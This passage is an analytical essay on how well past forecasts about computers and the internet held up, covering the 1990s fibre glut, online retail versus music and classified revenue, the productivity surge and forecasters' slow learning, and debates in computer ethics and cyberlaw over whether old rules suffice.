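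In late 2000, the head of Level 3, a company that was laying fibre across the United States, still cited this growth as proof that the supply of fibre could not meet demand. More than a dozen companies built expensive networks because they believed the same thing, according to Neowin's *Wildly optimistic data drove telecoms to build fiber glut*. Between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, the length of long-distance fibre in the United States grew about fivefold. Better equipment let each fibre carry about 100 times as much, so potential capacity grew about 500-fold. Odlyzko's *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* estimates that demand grew only about fourfold.

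Fourfold is surprisingly low for an internet that was doubling every year, but the internet was still a small part of the network. Odlyzko's figures for 1997 are enough to reproduce the estimate:

| Use of the network | Share of bandwidth, end of 1997 | Growth per year | Size four years later (1997 total = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice calls | 45% | 10% | 0.66 |
| Companies' private data lines and similar | 45% | 40% | 1.73 |
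| Internet | 10% | 100% | 1.60 |
| Total | 100% | | 3.99 |

If the internet had grown 12.5-fold a year, it alone would have needed roughly 2,500 times the bandwidth of the whole 1997 network, so even a 500-fold expansion would have been too small. The builders' plans made sense if one believed that growth rate. According to Coffman and Odlyzko's *Growth of the Internet* (2001), the telecoms crash of 2000 came when investors realised how far capacity exceeded traffic. When Dave Taht later asked about the redundant fibre, Odlyzko said his impression was that much of it never carried any traffic, because better fibre came on the market. Companies did pull some of the newer fibre through empty conduits they had buried earlier.

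Many people in the industry knew the claim was false. Odlyzko asked network engineers about it in 2010 and reported their answers in *off-topic: summary on Internet traffic growth myths*. Those at large carriers had mostly stopped believing it by the late 1990s, but some didn't want to criticise a colleague in front of outsiders. The myth was also useful, because expansion plans get little scrutiny when demand is exploding. At the end of 2000 Odlyzko met managers of AT&T's own internet service, who had been telling customers that internet traffic was growing tenfold a year. AT&T's traffic was growing fourfold, so they believed they were losing market share. He convinced them that overall traffic was only doubling each year, which meant their share was doubling too, and many of them seemed disappointed.

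The fibre builders made a same-trend claim, although they are usually remembered as believers in a revolution. They wrongly forecast that the growth of 1995 and 1996 would continue. Coffman and Odlyzko also made a same-trend claim, but they used the growth rate of the whole decade, and their forecast was right. In 1998 they predicted that data would overtake voice on American long-distance networks around 2002, and it did so at about that time.

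### Shops, songs and small ads

The internet changed some industries much faster than others. In 1999 the Commerce Department reported in *The Emerging Digital Economy II* that online commerce was growing faster than the previous year's most optimistic projections. It still made up less than 1 percent of retail sales.

The table gives approximate U.S. figures, not adjusted for inflation, from the Census Bureau and the record and newspaper industries' trade associations.

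| Year | Online share of retail sales | Recorded-music revenue | Newspaper classified revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 1% | $14.3 billion | $19.6 billion |
| 2005 | 2.5% | $12.3 billion | $17.3 billion |
| 2010 | 4.5% | $7.0 billion | $5.6 billion |

By 2010 record companies had lost half of their revenue and newspapers about 70 percent of their classified revenue. Online shopping's share of retail sales had risen by less than four percentage points, and it didn't reach about 16 percent until the 2020s. In 2005, the year Krugman had picked, music revenue was down by only 14 percent and classified revenue by 12 percent, so a sceptic who checked the figures then would have felt fairly confident.

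Part of the difference is physical. A shop that sells sofas online needs warehouses and vans to store them, deliver them and sometimes take them back, and these take years to build up. The internet can deliver a song or a classified ad by itself. The U.S. Department of Commerce noted in 1998 that the technology to deliver such content digitally existed or soon would. Anyone who sorted industries by whether their product could be delivered online would have got the order roughly right.

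Prices also mattered. A shopper who buys shoes from a website instead of a mall still pays for them, and retail statistics record the sale as online. From 1999 the file-sharing service Napster let people copy songs for free, and Apple's online store later sold single songs for 99 cents to people who might otherwise have bought an album. Craigslist, a local advertising website, made most listings free. In these cases most of the money disappeared, so revenue could fall much faster than people changed their habits. The comparison with retail is therefore somewhat unfair, because the retail measure tracks where people spend, while the music and advertising measures track how much they pay.

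Classified advertising could also move online suddenly. Buyers look where there are the most ads, and sellers advertise where there are the most buyers. This protected newspapers for years, but it sped up their losses once buyers and sellers began to leave. The recession that began at the end of 2007 made newspaper classifieds fall faster, because they were largely for jobs, houses and cars.

Retail looks much more like the older technologies. Odlyzko wrote in 2000 that, apart from the web and browsers, new internet products and services still took about a decade to reach most of their potential users, and he later called "Internet time" a myth. A decade was not long enough for most shopping to move online, partly because the retail total includes petrol, groceries and cars, which few people bought online. The total also leaves out airline tickets, which travellers took to buying online early,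 although Stoll had doubted anyone would order them over a network.

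## Did economists foresee the productivity surge of the 1990s?

Krugman defended his forecast about the internet with productivity figures that had puzzled economists since long before the web. In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow, who had sat on the automation commission of the 1960s, wrote in The New York Times Book Review that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) cites figures showing that American output per hour grew by about 3.1 percent a year from 1950 to 1972, 1.3 percent from 1972 to 1988 and only 0.8 percent from 1988 to 1996. Companies had meanwhile spent billions of dollars on computers, and economists called the mismatch the Solow paradox, or the productivity paradox.

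Growth then sped up to about 2.7 percent a year between 1996 and 1999, and economists now date the change to about 1995. Forecasts of this surge are unusually easy to score because several institutions forecast the same quantity every year.

### Two answers to Solow

Triplett (1998) reviewed the usual explanations of the paradox. Some economists thought official statistics exaggerated how fast computers were getting cheaper. Others thought computers were most common in industries whose output is hard to measure, such as finance. Two other explanations had clearer implications for the future.

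In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), Paul David argued that large productivity gains from computers were probably still to come, as they had been for electricity at the same stage. In 1899 electricity supplied about 5 percent of the horsepower driving machinery in American factories, and productivity did not surge until twenty years later. Computers provided 0.56 percent of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1979, 4.9 percent in 1985 and 13.8 percent in 1990. David concluded that computerisation in the late 1980s had got about as far as electrification had in 1900.

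This was a same-pace claim, and David set no date for the payoff. Taken literally, the comparison puts the surge around 2007, about twenty years after the late 1980s, so it had the right direction but was roughly a decade late. David was slow to see that the payoff had begun. In January 2000 he noted that productivity growth had recovered to about 2 percent, but he still described a strong resurgence as a future possibility.

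David was cautious because the personal computer of the 1980s had replaced single-purpose machines, such as the dedicated word processor, without much changing how offices organised their work. It gave office workers better-looking reports and new things to do, but choosing a format, fixing the printer and backing up the file could use up the time a typist saved on a letter. David called the computer enthusiasts' error "technological presbyopia", or long-sightedness, because they saw the distant future clearly and the obstacles just ahead of them poorly. Naik defended the failed forecasts in *Megamistakes* in a similar way.

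The second, simpler answer was that computers were too small a part of the country's capital to have made much difference. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, who worked at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, gave this answer in *Computers and Output Growth Revisited* (1994), responding to the same complaint that companies were not getting their money's worth from computers. They thought there was no puzzle and that people had expected too much.

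### How growth accounting works

Oliner and Sichel used growth accounting, a method that Solow had introduced in 1957. It divides the growth of output among the things that businesses use to produce it:

contribution of an input = its share of income × its growth rate

The remainder is growth in total factor productivity. Reed College's *Information Technology and Productivity* gives a typical result from the economist Edward Denison. US national income grew by 3.89 percent a year between 1948 and 1973. Labour contributed 1.46 percentage points of that growth, capital 0.77 and total factor productivity 1.66.

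The formula uses income shares on the assumption that firms buy each kind of equipment until another dollar of it only just pays for itself. Its share of income then measures how much output rises when firms use 1 percent more of it. Computers have to earn a lot to pay for themselves. Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, estimated that in 1997 a personal computer had to earn a normal return of 4 percent, plus about 30 percent to cover depreciation and 34 percent to cover the fall in computer prices. A company with $1,000 of PCs therefore needed them to bring in about $680 that year. Even so, computer hardware earned only 1.4 percent of business income in the early 1990s, because companies owned so little of it compared with buildings and other machines.

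The same formula gives a small contribution for the early 1990s and a much larger one a few years later:

| Computer hardware in US business | 1991–95 | 1996–99 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of income | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| Growth of the stock per year | 17.5% | 36.0% |
| Contribution to growth (share × growth) | 0.25 points | 0.65 points |
| Growth of total output per year | 2.8% | 4.9% |

(Oliner and Sichel's own contributions are 0.24 and 0.62 points, because they multiplied year by year and then averaged.)

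The income share rose by less than a third, while the stock of computers began to grow twice as fast. To forecast the larger contribution in 1994, someone would have had to predict this burst of buying. The formula could not be used to predict it, because it measures what computers have already added. Oliner and Sichel's 1994 answer was therefore a good account of the previous twenty years, but anyone who used it to forecast little from computers in the next five was assuming that the trend would continue, and that assumption soon proved wrong.

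David thought the argument about small shares was valid but incomplete. It explained why computers had added little, but not the bigger mystery of why total factor productivity had almost stopped growing. By his figures, its growth fell from 1.45 percent a year in 1929–66 to 0.04 percent in 1966–89. Oliner and Sichel acknowledged that their method could not explain this slowdown.

### What changed by 2000

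By 2000 Oliner and Sichel had reached the opposite conclusion with essentially the same method. Output per hour had grown 1.05 percentage points a year faster in the second half of the 1990s than in the first. Giving workers more computers, software and communication equipment accounted for 0.46 points of this, and efficiency gains at computer makers and their chip suppliers accounted for another 0.26. Together these made up about two-thirds of the speed-up. Most of the rest was faster growth in total factor productivity elsewhere in the economy, which growth accounting measures without identifying its cause.

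Online sales had little to do with the productivity surge. Oliner and Sichel took a generous estimate of online sales in 1999, $135 billion including sales between businesses, and assumed that selling online saved a tenth of the cost. The saving came to about $15 billion, or 0.2 percent of an output of $7 trillion, and had built up over several years.

Other economists disagreed about how much computers had contributed. For 1996–98, Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh put hardware's contribution to growth at 0.36 percentage points a year, while Karl Whelan put it at 0.82. Michael Kiley estimated that computers had been reducing growth since the mid-1970s, because he assumed that installing them disrupts a firm's work, and firms were installing many. Oliner and Sichel objected that computer systems need constant attention even when they are old, so most of the disruption would continue after the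 boom, whereas Kiley's model implied that it would disappear.

The standard method assumes that all equipment earns a normal return, so it counts even a useless purchase as a contribution to growth. That assumption was doubtful in 1999, when telecom companies were laying fibre that many of them would never use. The error could have led Oliner and Sichel to give computers too much credit for the speed-up in output per hour, but it could not have produced the speed-up itself, which statisticians measure separately.

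### How forecasters learned

Economists who make long-run forecasts have to decide each year whether the latest productivity figure is a fluke or the start of something new. Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004), in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, found that one simple rule closely reproduces what forecasters did:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.115 × (latest year's growth − old estimate)

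This has the same form as Kahneman and Tversky's correction for intuitive forecasts, with the old estimate in place of the class average. The fraction 0.115, called the gain, is small because annual productivity growth is noisy. Growth typically changes about as much from one year to the next as it did in the lasting shifts of the 1970s and 1990s. In the researchers' model, each year's growth is a trend plus noise, and the trend drifts. A gain of 0.115 is the best choice if the variance of the trend's yearly drift is about 1.5 percent of the variance of the noise.

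Suppose a forecaster in January 1996 believed the long-run rate was 1.5 percent. In the figures as revised by 2004, growth in 1996 was 2.5 percent, so the new estimate is 1.5 + 0.115 × (2.5 − 1.5), or about 1.6. Growth in 1997 was 1.6 percent, so the estimate stays the same. The table continues this calculation. It also shows the results Edge and colleagues got by applying the rule to the figures published at the time, and the average answer in the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Survey of Professional Forecasters.

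| Start of year | Growth in the previous year (revised) | Rule, revised figures | Rule, figures of the time | Professional forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 0.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| 1997 | 2.5% | 1.6% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| 1998 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| 1999 | 2.6% | 1.7% | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| 2000 | 2.7% | 1.8% | 1.9% | 2.4% |
| 2001 | 2.8% | 1.9% | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| 2002 | 2.2% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.2% |
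| 2003 | 4.8% | 2.3% | 2.2% | 2.4% |
| 2004 | 4.2% | 2.5% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

The forecasters' answers are higher than the rule's, perhaps because some of them had a slightly different measure of productivity in mind. But the two series moved in the same direction almost every year, and both dipped in 1997 and 2002.

Under this rule, if the true trend jumps and then stays at its new level, the gap between the estimate and the truth shrinks by 11.5 percent a year, so closing half of it takes nearly six years. A forecaster could react faster by using a larger gain, but with a gain of 0.22 the estimate reached 3.2 percent by 2004, well above anything the professionals believed and much further from what followed.

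Bad data made the forecasts worse in the first few years. In January 1997 the published figures put productivity growth for 1996 at 0.7 percent, but by January 2000 the figure for that year had been revised to 2.7 percent. Forecasters who looked for a speed-up in early 1997 would have found a slowdown. Better data would have helped only for a short time, because by 2000 the rule gives nearly the same estimate with either set of figures. Part of the jump in forecasts in 2000 came from statisticians starting to count business software as investment. Forecasters told the Philadelphia survey that this revision had raised their long-run growth estimates by about 0.2 percentage points.

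Forecasters had been just as slow to recognize the productivity slowdown of the 1970s. In 1970, the White House's Council of Economic Advisers estimated trend productivity growth at 2.8 percent. It cut the estimate to 2.4 percent in 1974, 2.1 percent in 1977 and 1.5 percent in 1979, several years after the slowdown began. So forecasters' slowness to recognize the 1990s surge may not have come from any particular doubt about computers.

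### Four years of surprises

Forecasts of total output were similarly cautious. For the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Krane (2003) reviewed five sets of forecasts, from Federal Reserve policymakers, the White House, the Congressional Budget Office and two surveys of mostly private economists. Early each year from 1996 to 1999, all five forecast growth of between 1.8 and 2.8 percent. According to the first full estimates, the economy grew by 3.1, 3.7, 4.3 and 4.2 percent in those years.

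Every forecaster's predictions were too low in every year, by an average of 1.5 to 1.8 points. None of them had made four errors in a row in the same direction between 1980 and 1995. Based on their earlier records, the chance of an error this large on the low side was about 1 in 6 in any year. If the errors had been independent, the chance of four in a row would have been about 1 in 1,300.

Krane found that the forecasters had not changed their methods. They treated each surprise as temporary, and their forecasts kept returning to a long-run growth rate of 2 to 2.5 percent. The same approach had produced errors that averaged close to zero from 1980 to 1995.

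Several kinds of evidence together finally changed forecasters' minds. Inflation had stayed low while unemployment was low, which suggested the economy was not overstretched. Growth had continued through the Asian financial crisis of 1997 and Russia's default in 1998. Forecasters were also underestimating every major part of private domestic spending, so the strength could not be limited to one industry. In early 2000 they raised their long-run forecasts for economic growth to about 3 percent.

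The boom ended soon afterward. Early in 2001 most forecasters expected growth of 2.3 to 2.6 percent for the year, but a recession began in March and the economy grew by about 0.5 percent. Even the ten most pessimistic forecasters in one survey had predicted 1.2 percent on average. In February, forecasters in the Philadelphia survey expected business investment to rise by 4.5 percent, but it fell by 9.4 percent, led by high-technology equipment.

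### Why Greenspan suspected a change

Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, was years ahead of most forecasters. David quotes him telling a House of Representatives committee in July 1996 that the country was living through "one of those rare, perhaps once-in-a-century events". Greenspan attributed it to the transistor and the technologies that came from it.

Greenspan later explained that he had been struck by figures that did not fit together. Companies were ordering more and more high-technology equipment, which suggested that it was paying off. Hourly pay was rising while prices rose slowly, and yet profit margins were widening. These quantities are linked by a rough identity:

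growth of prices = growth of hourly pay − growth of output per hour + effect of wider profit margins

As a hypothetical example, if pay rises by 3.5 percent, prices rise by 2 percent and profit margins do not shrink, output per hour must have grown by at least 1.5 percent, even if the official figure is lower. Greenspan also had his staff break the official data down by industry. According to these figures, productivity in many services had been falling for years, which he found hard to believe because the businesses were profitable. He concluded that the statistics were missing output, and in September 1996 he persuaded his colleagues not to raise interest rates.

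The later revisions supported Greenspan. His former deputy, Alan Blinder, had estimated in 1997 that trend productivity growth was 1.1 percent a year, which, as Edge and colleagues note, matched the average of the previous 23 years. This is the closest thing in the episode to a direct test of a continuity forecast against a discontinuity forecast on the same question, and the discontinuity forecast proved more accurate. But Greenspan's evidence included rising orders for equipment, which were less reliable than they looked. Orders kept rising until 2000, when it emerged that many buyers had misjudged what the equipment would earn.

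### Gordon's doubts and the end of the boom

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, was the best-known sceptic. In 1999 he argued that, after adjusting for the business cycle, all of the improvement in productivity had come from the factories that made computers. On this view, the companies that used computers had gained nothing from them.

Oliner and Sichel reproduced Gordon's calculation. Computer makers' share of business output had risen from 0.9 to 1.5 percent, and their own productivity growth had risen from 25.1 to 35.1 percent a year. Their contribution to national productivity growth therefore rose by 0.015 × 35.1 − 0.009 × 25.1, or 0.3 percentage points. In Gordon's original data, trend productivity growth had also risen by 0.3 points, so he concluded that computer makers accounted for the whole improvement. Revised data raised the improvement to 0.5 points, and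 his conclusion no longer followed.

Gordon broadened his case in a 2000 article that asked whether the "New Economy" measured up to the great inventions of the past. He now credited the improvement to makers of durable goods in general, and still found none in the other 88 percent of the private economy. He also thought that computers and the internet mattered less than electricity, the car or indoor plumbing had. He argued that people often used the internet for things they already did, such as ordering from a catalogue, and that it gave them no more hours in the day. This same-use claim was much like those earlier sceptics had made about electric motors and computers.

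For a few years the evidence went against Gordon. Productivity usually does badly in a recession, but Krane reports that it grew at an annual rate of about 4 percent between early 2001 and the autumn of 2002, even though companies had cut back on computers. Gordon raised his estimate of the trend in productivity growth from 1.85 percent in 1999 to 2.25 percent in 2000 and 2.5 percent in 2003.

Productivity growth slowed from about 2005. According to Kishor's *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?*, a 2026 article on the economics blog Econbrowser, professional forecasters were also predicting 2.5 percent annual growth by 2004, but productivity grew by only 1.3 percent a year over the following decade. Gordon had been right that the boom would not last, but he had largely abandoned that view before growth slowed.

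Kishor compares three decades of these ten-year forecasts with what happened. The median forecast stayed at 1.5 percent from 1992 to 1998, but growth over the ten years after each forecast was between 2.1 and 2.7 percent. Forecasts were too low before the boom and too high at the end of it because forecasters followed the recent past both times. Forecasters cut their forecast to 1.3 percent in February 2023, in the first survey after the release of ChatGPT, and had raised it to 1.8 percent by early 2026.

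Official figures in February 1997 showed that productivity had grown by just 0.7 percent a year over the previous decade, so a forecast of 1.5 percent was already optimistic. Forecasters might still have done better by looking further back. A constant forecast of 2 percent, close to the average for the half-century after the Second World War, would have been more accurate than theirs both in the 1990s and in 2004. Coffman and Odlyzko's forecast of internet traffic had succeeded for a similar reason. But this is easier to see in hindsight, and forecasting 2 percent would have looked rather foolish in 1995, after more than twenty years of slow growth.

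### Steam, electricity and computers compared

Solow's remark implied that computers should have shown up in the productivity statistics by 1987. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts checked this in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (2001) by applying growth accounting to earlier technologies. For each one, he added up the contribution of the new equipment, the efficiency gains of the industries that supplied it and, for electricity, the estimated gains from reorganising factories.

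| Technology | Period | Contribution to growth per year | As a share of growth in output per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 points | 4% |
| | 1800–1830 | 0.01 points | 2% |
| | 1830–1860 | 0.26 points | 24% |
| Electricity, US | 1899–1929 | 0.56 points | 28% |
| | 1919–1929 only | 0.98 points | 47% |
| Information technology, US | 1974–1990 | 0.69 points | 30% |
| | 1991–1995 | 0.79 points | 55% |
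| | 1996–2000 | 1.86 points | 56% |

By this measure, computers and communication equipment were already contributing more in the years of Solow's complaint than steam did at any time up to 1860. Crafts thought the real paradox was that economists had expected more so soon.

Steam contributed little to Britain's economy at first because so little steam power was in use. British steam engines had a total of about 35,000 horsepower in 1800 and 160,000 in 1830, and water power stayed cheaper for most users. One historian estimated that without James Watt's improved engine of 1769, Britain's national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1 percent lower. After 1830, most of steam's contribution came from railways.

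The figures for electricity and computers are closer than the table suggests. American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, so a machine that is twice as powerful for the same price counts as more investment. Nobody has comparable prices for electric motors. Crafts estimated that removing the adjustment would lower the figure for information technology in 1974–90 by a little under 0.2 points, to about 0.5, which is much the same as electricity's. But he had no estimate of what companies gained by reorganising around computers. For electricity in the 1920s, the equivalent gain was the largest item, at 0.7 of the 0.98 points.

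Steam is the safer comparison. Even if steam had produced all the productivity gains in British cotton, wool and iron, it would have added only about 0.2 percentage points a year, so its contribution would still be smaller. All these figures measure the gross contribution of the new equipment, without subtracting what the same money would have earned in alternatives such as canals, gas lamps or filing cabinets.

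The delays varied widely between technologies. Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, found that steam had its largest effect on British growth about a century after Watt's invention. For electricity the delay was about forty years. Computers were contributing substantially within about forty years of the first business machine, even before the surge, and Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, describes the lag as substantial only for steam and electricity. A forecast that assumed steam's pace would have been much too slow for electricity and computers, and David's forecast, which assumed electricity's pace, was too slow for computers.

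## Were the moral and legal problems of computers and the internet old ones?

The same-problem claim, that existing concepts and rules will do, can't be checked against official figures the way a productivity forecast can, but philosophers and lawyers argued about it openly in the case of computers. The philosophers' dispute goes back to 1976, when Walter Maner was teaching medical ethics at Old Dominion University. He noticed that ethical problems often became more complicated when computers were involved, and thought that some of the resulting problems were entirely new. His colleague Deborah Johnson thought that computers only gave old problems "a new twist". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer and Information Ethics*, the "uniqueness debate" in computer ethics grew out of their discussions.

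### Policy vacuums and new species

In *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985), James Moor argued that computers raise so many moral questions because they are "logically malleable", meaning that people can make them do anything that can be described as inputs, outputs and logical steps. Computers therefore let people do new things, and the rules for these are often poor or missing. Moor called this lack of adequate rules a policy vacuum.

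Lawmakers often lack a clear concept of what they are regulating, which Moor called a conceptual vacuum. Before deciding how to protect computer programs, for example, they have to decide what a program is. It could be the expression of an idea, which copyright traditionally protects, a process, which patents protect, or just an idea, which nobody owns. The theft of an office computer raises no such question, so Moor left it to ordinary law and ethics.

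Moor also wrote that people at first treat computers as tools for standard jobs and ask how well the machines do them, but later have to ask what the job is. In the 1984 American presidential election, for example, television networks used computers to project the winner while people in more than half the states were still voting. Computers could count votes efficiently, but it was no longer clear what a fair election was. Moor forecast similar changes in work, money and education over the coming decades. His forecast is too vague to score properly, but it was a better guide than the same-use claims of the 1950s.

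In *Sorting Out the Uniqueness of Computer-Ethical Issues*, Johnson (2001) called the moral problems of computing new species of familiar moral issues. They still concern privacy, property or harm, but some new feature makes the usual rules hard to apply. For example, how private an email should be depends on whether it is more like a letter, a postcard or a phone call. Johnson also thought that copying old rules could waste an opportunity. Some early programmers saw that everyone could have a copy of a program without taking it from anyone else, which had never quite been true of other property.

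### Maner's test

Maner (1996), in *Is Computer Ethics Unique?*, proposed that a moral problem is unique to computing if it has no satisfactory analogy. Such an analogy must involve a machine other than a computer and let people readily transfer their moral intuitions to the new case.

One of Maner's examples is a hospital computer in Washington, D.C., which stored the date as the number of days since January 1, 1900, in 16 bits that could hold nothing larger than 2^15 − 1, or 32,767. On September 19, 1989, the count reached 32,768. The whole system collapsed, and the staff had to work by hand for a long time. Maner rejects the analogy with a car's odometer, which also runs out of digits and returns to zero, because the engine and brakes keep working when this happens.

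Maner is right about the odometer, but the blackout of November 1965 is a better analogy. A single protective relay, a kind of automatic switch, tripped at a power station in Ontario, and the failure spread through the grid until about 30 million people in Canada and the United States had no electricity. People who build a system that others depend on should find out what happens when one small part fails, and should have a backup. That moral intuition carries over easily to the hospital case, which doesn't seem to raise any further moral question, so the case fails Maner's own test.

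Another example is a programmer who moves half a cent a month from each of 100,000 bank accounts into his own. He makes $6,000 a year, and each customer loses six cents. Maner thinks this may be a new kind of stealing, because nobody loses anything they care about. Moor had described a programmer who kept the fractions of a cent left over when a bank rounded off interest, and called this "an ordinary case of stealing". Moor's view is more convincing, because the scheme closely resembles rigging a petrol pump to give every driver slightly too little fuel, which nobody doubts is fraud.

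Maner's best example is perfect copying, since someone who copies a file leaves the owner with the original. He rejects the photocopier as an analogy because photocopies get worse with each generation. A more serious problem with the analogy is that people disagreed about photocopying too. American courts had disagreed about when researchers could copy journal articles, and the Supreme Court had split four to four. Comparing digital copying to photocopying therefore gives us no ready intuition about it. By Maner's test, digital copying would count as unique to computers, even though much the same question was already unsettled for photocopiers.

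The test's result also depends on how hard someone looks for an analogy and how close a match they demand. The test is good for finding what has changed, but it can't prove that a problem is new.

Floridi and Sanders (2002), in *Mapping the foundationalist debate in computer ethics*, found none of Maner's cases "uncontroversially unique". They sorted the field into five positions:

- The "no resolution" approach holds that the problems are unsolvable dilemmas and that computer ethics has no foundation.
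- The professional approach treats the subject as training for people who work with computers.
- The radical approach, which is Maner's, holds that the problems are unique and need a discipline of their own.
- The conservative approach, which is Deborah Johnson's, holds that existing moral theories can deal with them.
- The innovative approach, which is Floridi and Sanders's own, holds that computers show the need for a new general theory, in which everything that exists has some moral worth as information.

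Johnson's view of moral theory is conservative, but she could consistently expect many new laws. Floridi and Sanders fairly object that her metaphor doesn't settle how different a new species is from its ancestors. But lawmakers who later dealt with copying and personal data relied on familiar ideas about property, privacy and harm, and they managed without a theory as sweeping as Floridi and Sanders's.

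In 1995 the philosopher Krystyna Górniak-Kocikowska made the boldest discontinuity forecast in this debate, predicting that computer ethics would grow into a single ethic for the whole world. She set no date, and it hasn't happened yet.

### The law of the horse

Lawyers had a similar argument. Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, took the title of *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996) from a dean of the University of Chicago's law school who was proud that it offered no course on the law of the horse. Many cases involve people who buy horses or get kicked by them, but students learn more by studying contracts and injuries in general. Easterbrook thought the same was true of cyberspace and advised lawyers to "develop a sound law of intellectual property, then apply it to computer networks".

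One of his reasons was that he expected whatever he knew about cyberspace to be out of date within five years, and he called his own predictions about it worthless. He also thought the changes were mostly a matter of degree. Computers made copying cheaper, as Gutenberg's press had. Cheaper copying might require more prosecutors, but "movement along a cost continuum does not call for change in legal substance".

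Easterbrook did want some legal changes, including clearer copyright law and property rights in domain names, since at the time anyone could register a famous name. For example, the website clinton96.org was a satire of Bill Clinton's campaign. He also suggested that files could carry their own copying terms, and that computers would read these terms and arrange any payment automatically.

Lawrence Lessig heard Easterbrook make this argument at a conference and spent years on a reply. In *The Law of the Horse*, Lessig (1999) argued that four things regulate what people do: law, social norms, markets and architecture, meaning the way the world around them is built. On the internet the architecture is code, the software and hardware that determine what people can do there. People write code and can change it, so a government can regulate behaviour indirectly by regulating code.

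Lessig's main example is pornography. A law against selling it to children works fairly well in a shop because the seller can see who is a child, but a website in the 1990s could not tell. Congress passed laws in 1996 and 1998 to keep such material from children online, and courts blocked both on free-speech grounds. Lessig proposed instead to require browsers to offer a "kids mode", which would tell websites that the user was a minor, and to require the sites to block those users from such material. Adults would not have had to identify themselves, and the rule would have been easy to enforce because two companies made 90 percent of browsers.

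Easterbrook's method would have led to the right general rule in this case, but not to a way to enforce it online. The rule had always depended on a fact about shops that nobody needed to write into the law. Congress never required a kids mode, but in 2025 California passed a fairly similar law that requires operating systems, starting in 2027, to tell apps the user's age bracket.

In 2009 several writers looked back at Lessig's book *Code*, which made the same argument at greater length. Tim Lee thought the internet had turned out "rather less malleable than Lessig imagined" and would have developed in much the same way whatever Congress did (Technology Liberation Front, *Tim Lee's Look at Lessig's Predictions in Code*, 2009). Thierer called Lessig's gloomy predictions "largely unwarranted" (*Cato Unbound Debate*, 2009).

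These verdicts were a little early, at least on privacy. In 1999 Lessig described P3P, a new standard that would let browsers negotiate with websites over personal data. He doubted that it would develop without government intervention, because websites could take the data for free. The standard's designers declared it obsolete in 2018, after few websites had used it properly.

### Would borders matter online?

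In *Law And Borders*, David Johnson and David Post (1996) made the much more radical forecast that efforts to control information at the border were "likely to prove futile", at least in countries that wanted to take part in global commerce. They reasoned that messages cross the internet at almost the same cost and speed whatever the distance, and that an internet address need not reveal where anyone is. There was also far too much traffic for governments to inspect, and a determined user could appear to be in another country.

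Johnson and Post also thought such control would be illegitimate. If Minnesota could regulate a foreign gambling site because Minnesotans could reach it, then Singapore and Iraq could regulate American sites for the same reason, and every site would be subject to every country's law. They proposed treating cyberspace as a separate place where users and system operators made the rules. Governments would mostly defer to those rules, as they already did to the rules of churches, clubs and stock exchanges.

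In *Against Cyberanarchy*, Goldsmith (1998) replied that internet users are still people in real places. He imagined a Seattle company that sells a digital copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* to someone in Singapore, where the book counts as illegal pornography. Singapore has the same interest in this sale as it would if the book came by post.

Countries had also long dealt with overlapping laws. The US Supreme Court had applied American competition law to London reinsurers for conduct that was legal in England. *The Globalization of Jurisdiction* (Berman, 2002) opens with a much older case, in which an English judge asked whether Tobago could "pass a law to bind the rights of the whole world".

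Goldsmith agreed that self-government made sense for some rules, such as contract terms that buyers and sellers can change by agreement, but he thought it made less sense for criminal law or other rules that protect third parties. He also accepted that faster and cheaper communication would change regulation, as the telegraph and telephone had.

Goldsmith's forecast was better. In 2000 a French court ordered the American company Yahoo to keep French users away from auctions of Nazi memorabilia. Yahoo said this was impossible, but experts told the court that the company could identify about 70 percent of French users from their internet addresses. Yahoo soon banned such items from its auctions altogether. In 2006 Congress passed a law against payments to illegal gambling sites. PartyGaming, which was based in Gibraltar and earned most of its revenue from Americans, left the US market, and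 its shares lost more than half their value in a day.

Governments put pressure on companies, which had offices, employees and bank accounts. They found this easier than stopping data at the border, which Johnson and Post had pictured officials trying to do.

Their forecast failed even more clearly in China, which blocked many foreign websites and still became the world's largest exporter. Easterbrook was also wrong to write that China "must follow the international consensus" if it wanted access to the rest of the network. In 2006 Goldsmith and Tim Wu described the return of government control in their book *Who Controls the Internet?*, which Kerr (2007) called a "countermanifesto" against the visions of the 1990s.

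Post (2002) still argued, in *Against "Against CyberAnarchy"*, that jurisdiction online was too complex for the existing tools alone. The overlapping laws that he and David Johnson had warned about did become a nuisance. When the European Union's data protection rules took effect in 2018, some American newspapers blocked European readers instead of complying. In November 2026 the Canadian law professor Michael Geist released a podcast episode on why the messaging service Signal might leave Canada over a bill on encryption and data retention.

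The internet also developed some self-government. Large platforms write and enforce rules on what their users can post, and since 1999 private arbitrators have settled many domain-name disputes. National law can still override the platforms' rules and the arbitrators' decisions.

### The special statutes

Most online activity fit existing law. Someone who buys shoes from a website makes an ordinary contract, and someone who sells shoes that don't exist commits ordinary fraud. But legislatures also wrote many special rules.

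Britain had no law against unauthorised access to computers when two men broke into Prestel, an online information service that predated the web, and got into Prince Philip's mailbox. Prosecutors charged them with forgery instead. In 1988 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, cleared them because using someone else's password did not create a forged document. Parliament made such access a crime in 1990, much as Germany had passed a special law on stolen electricity ninety years earlier.

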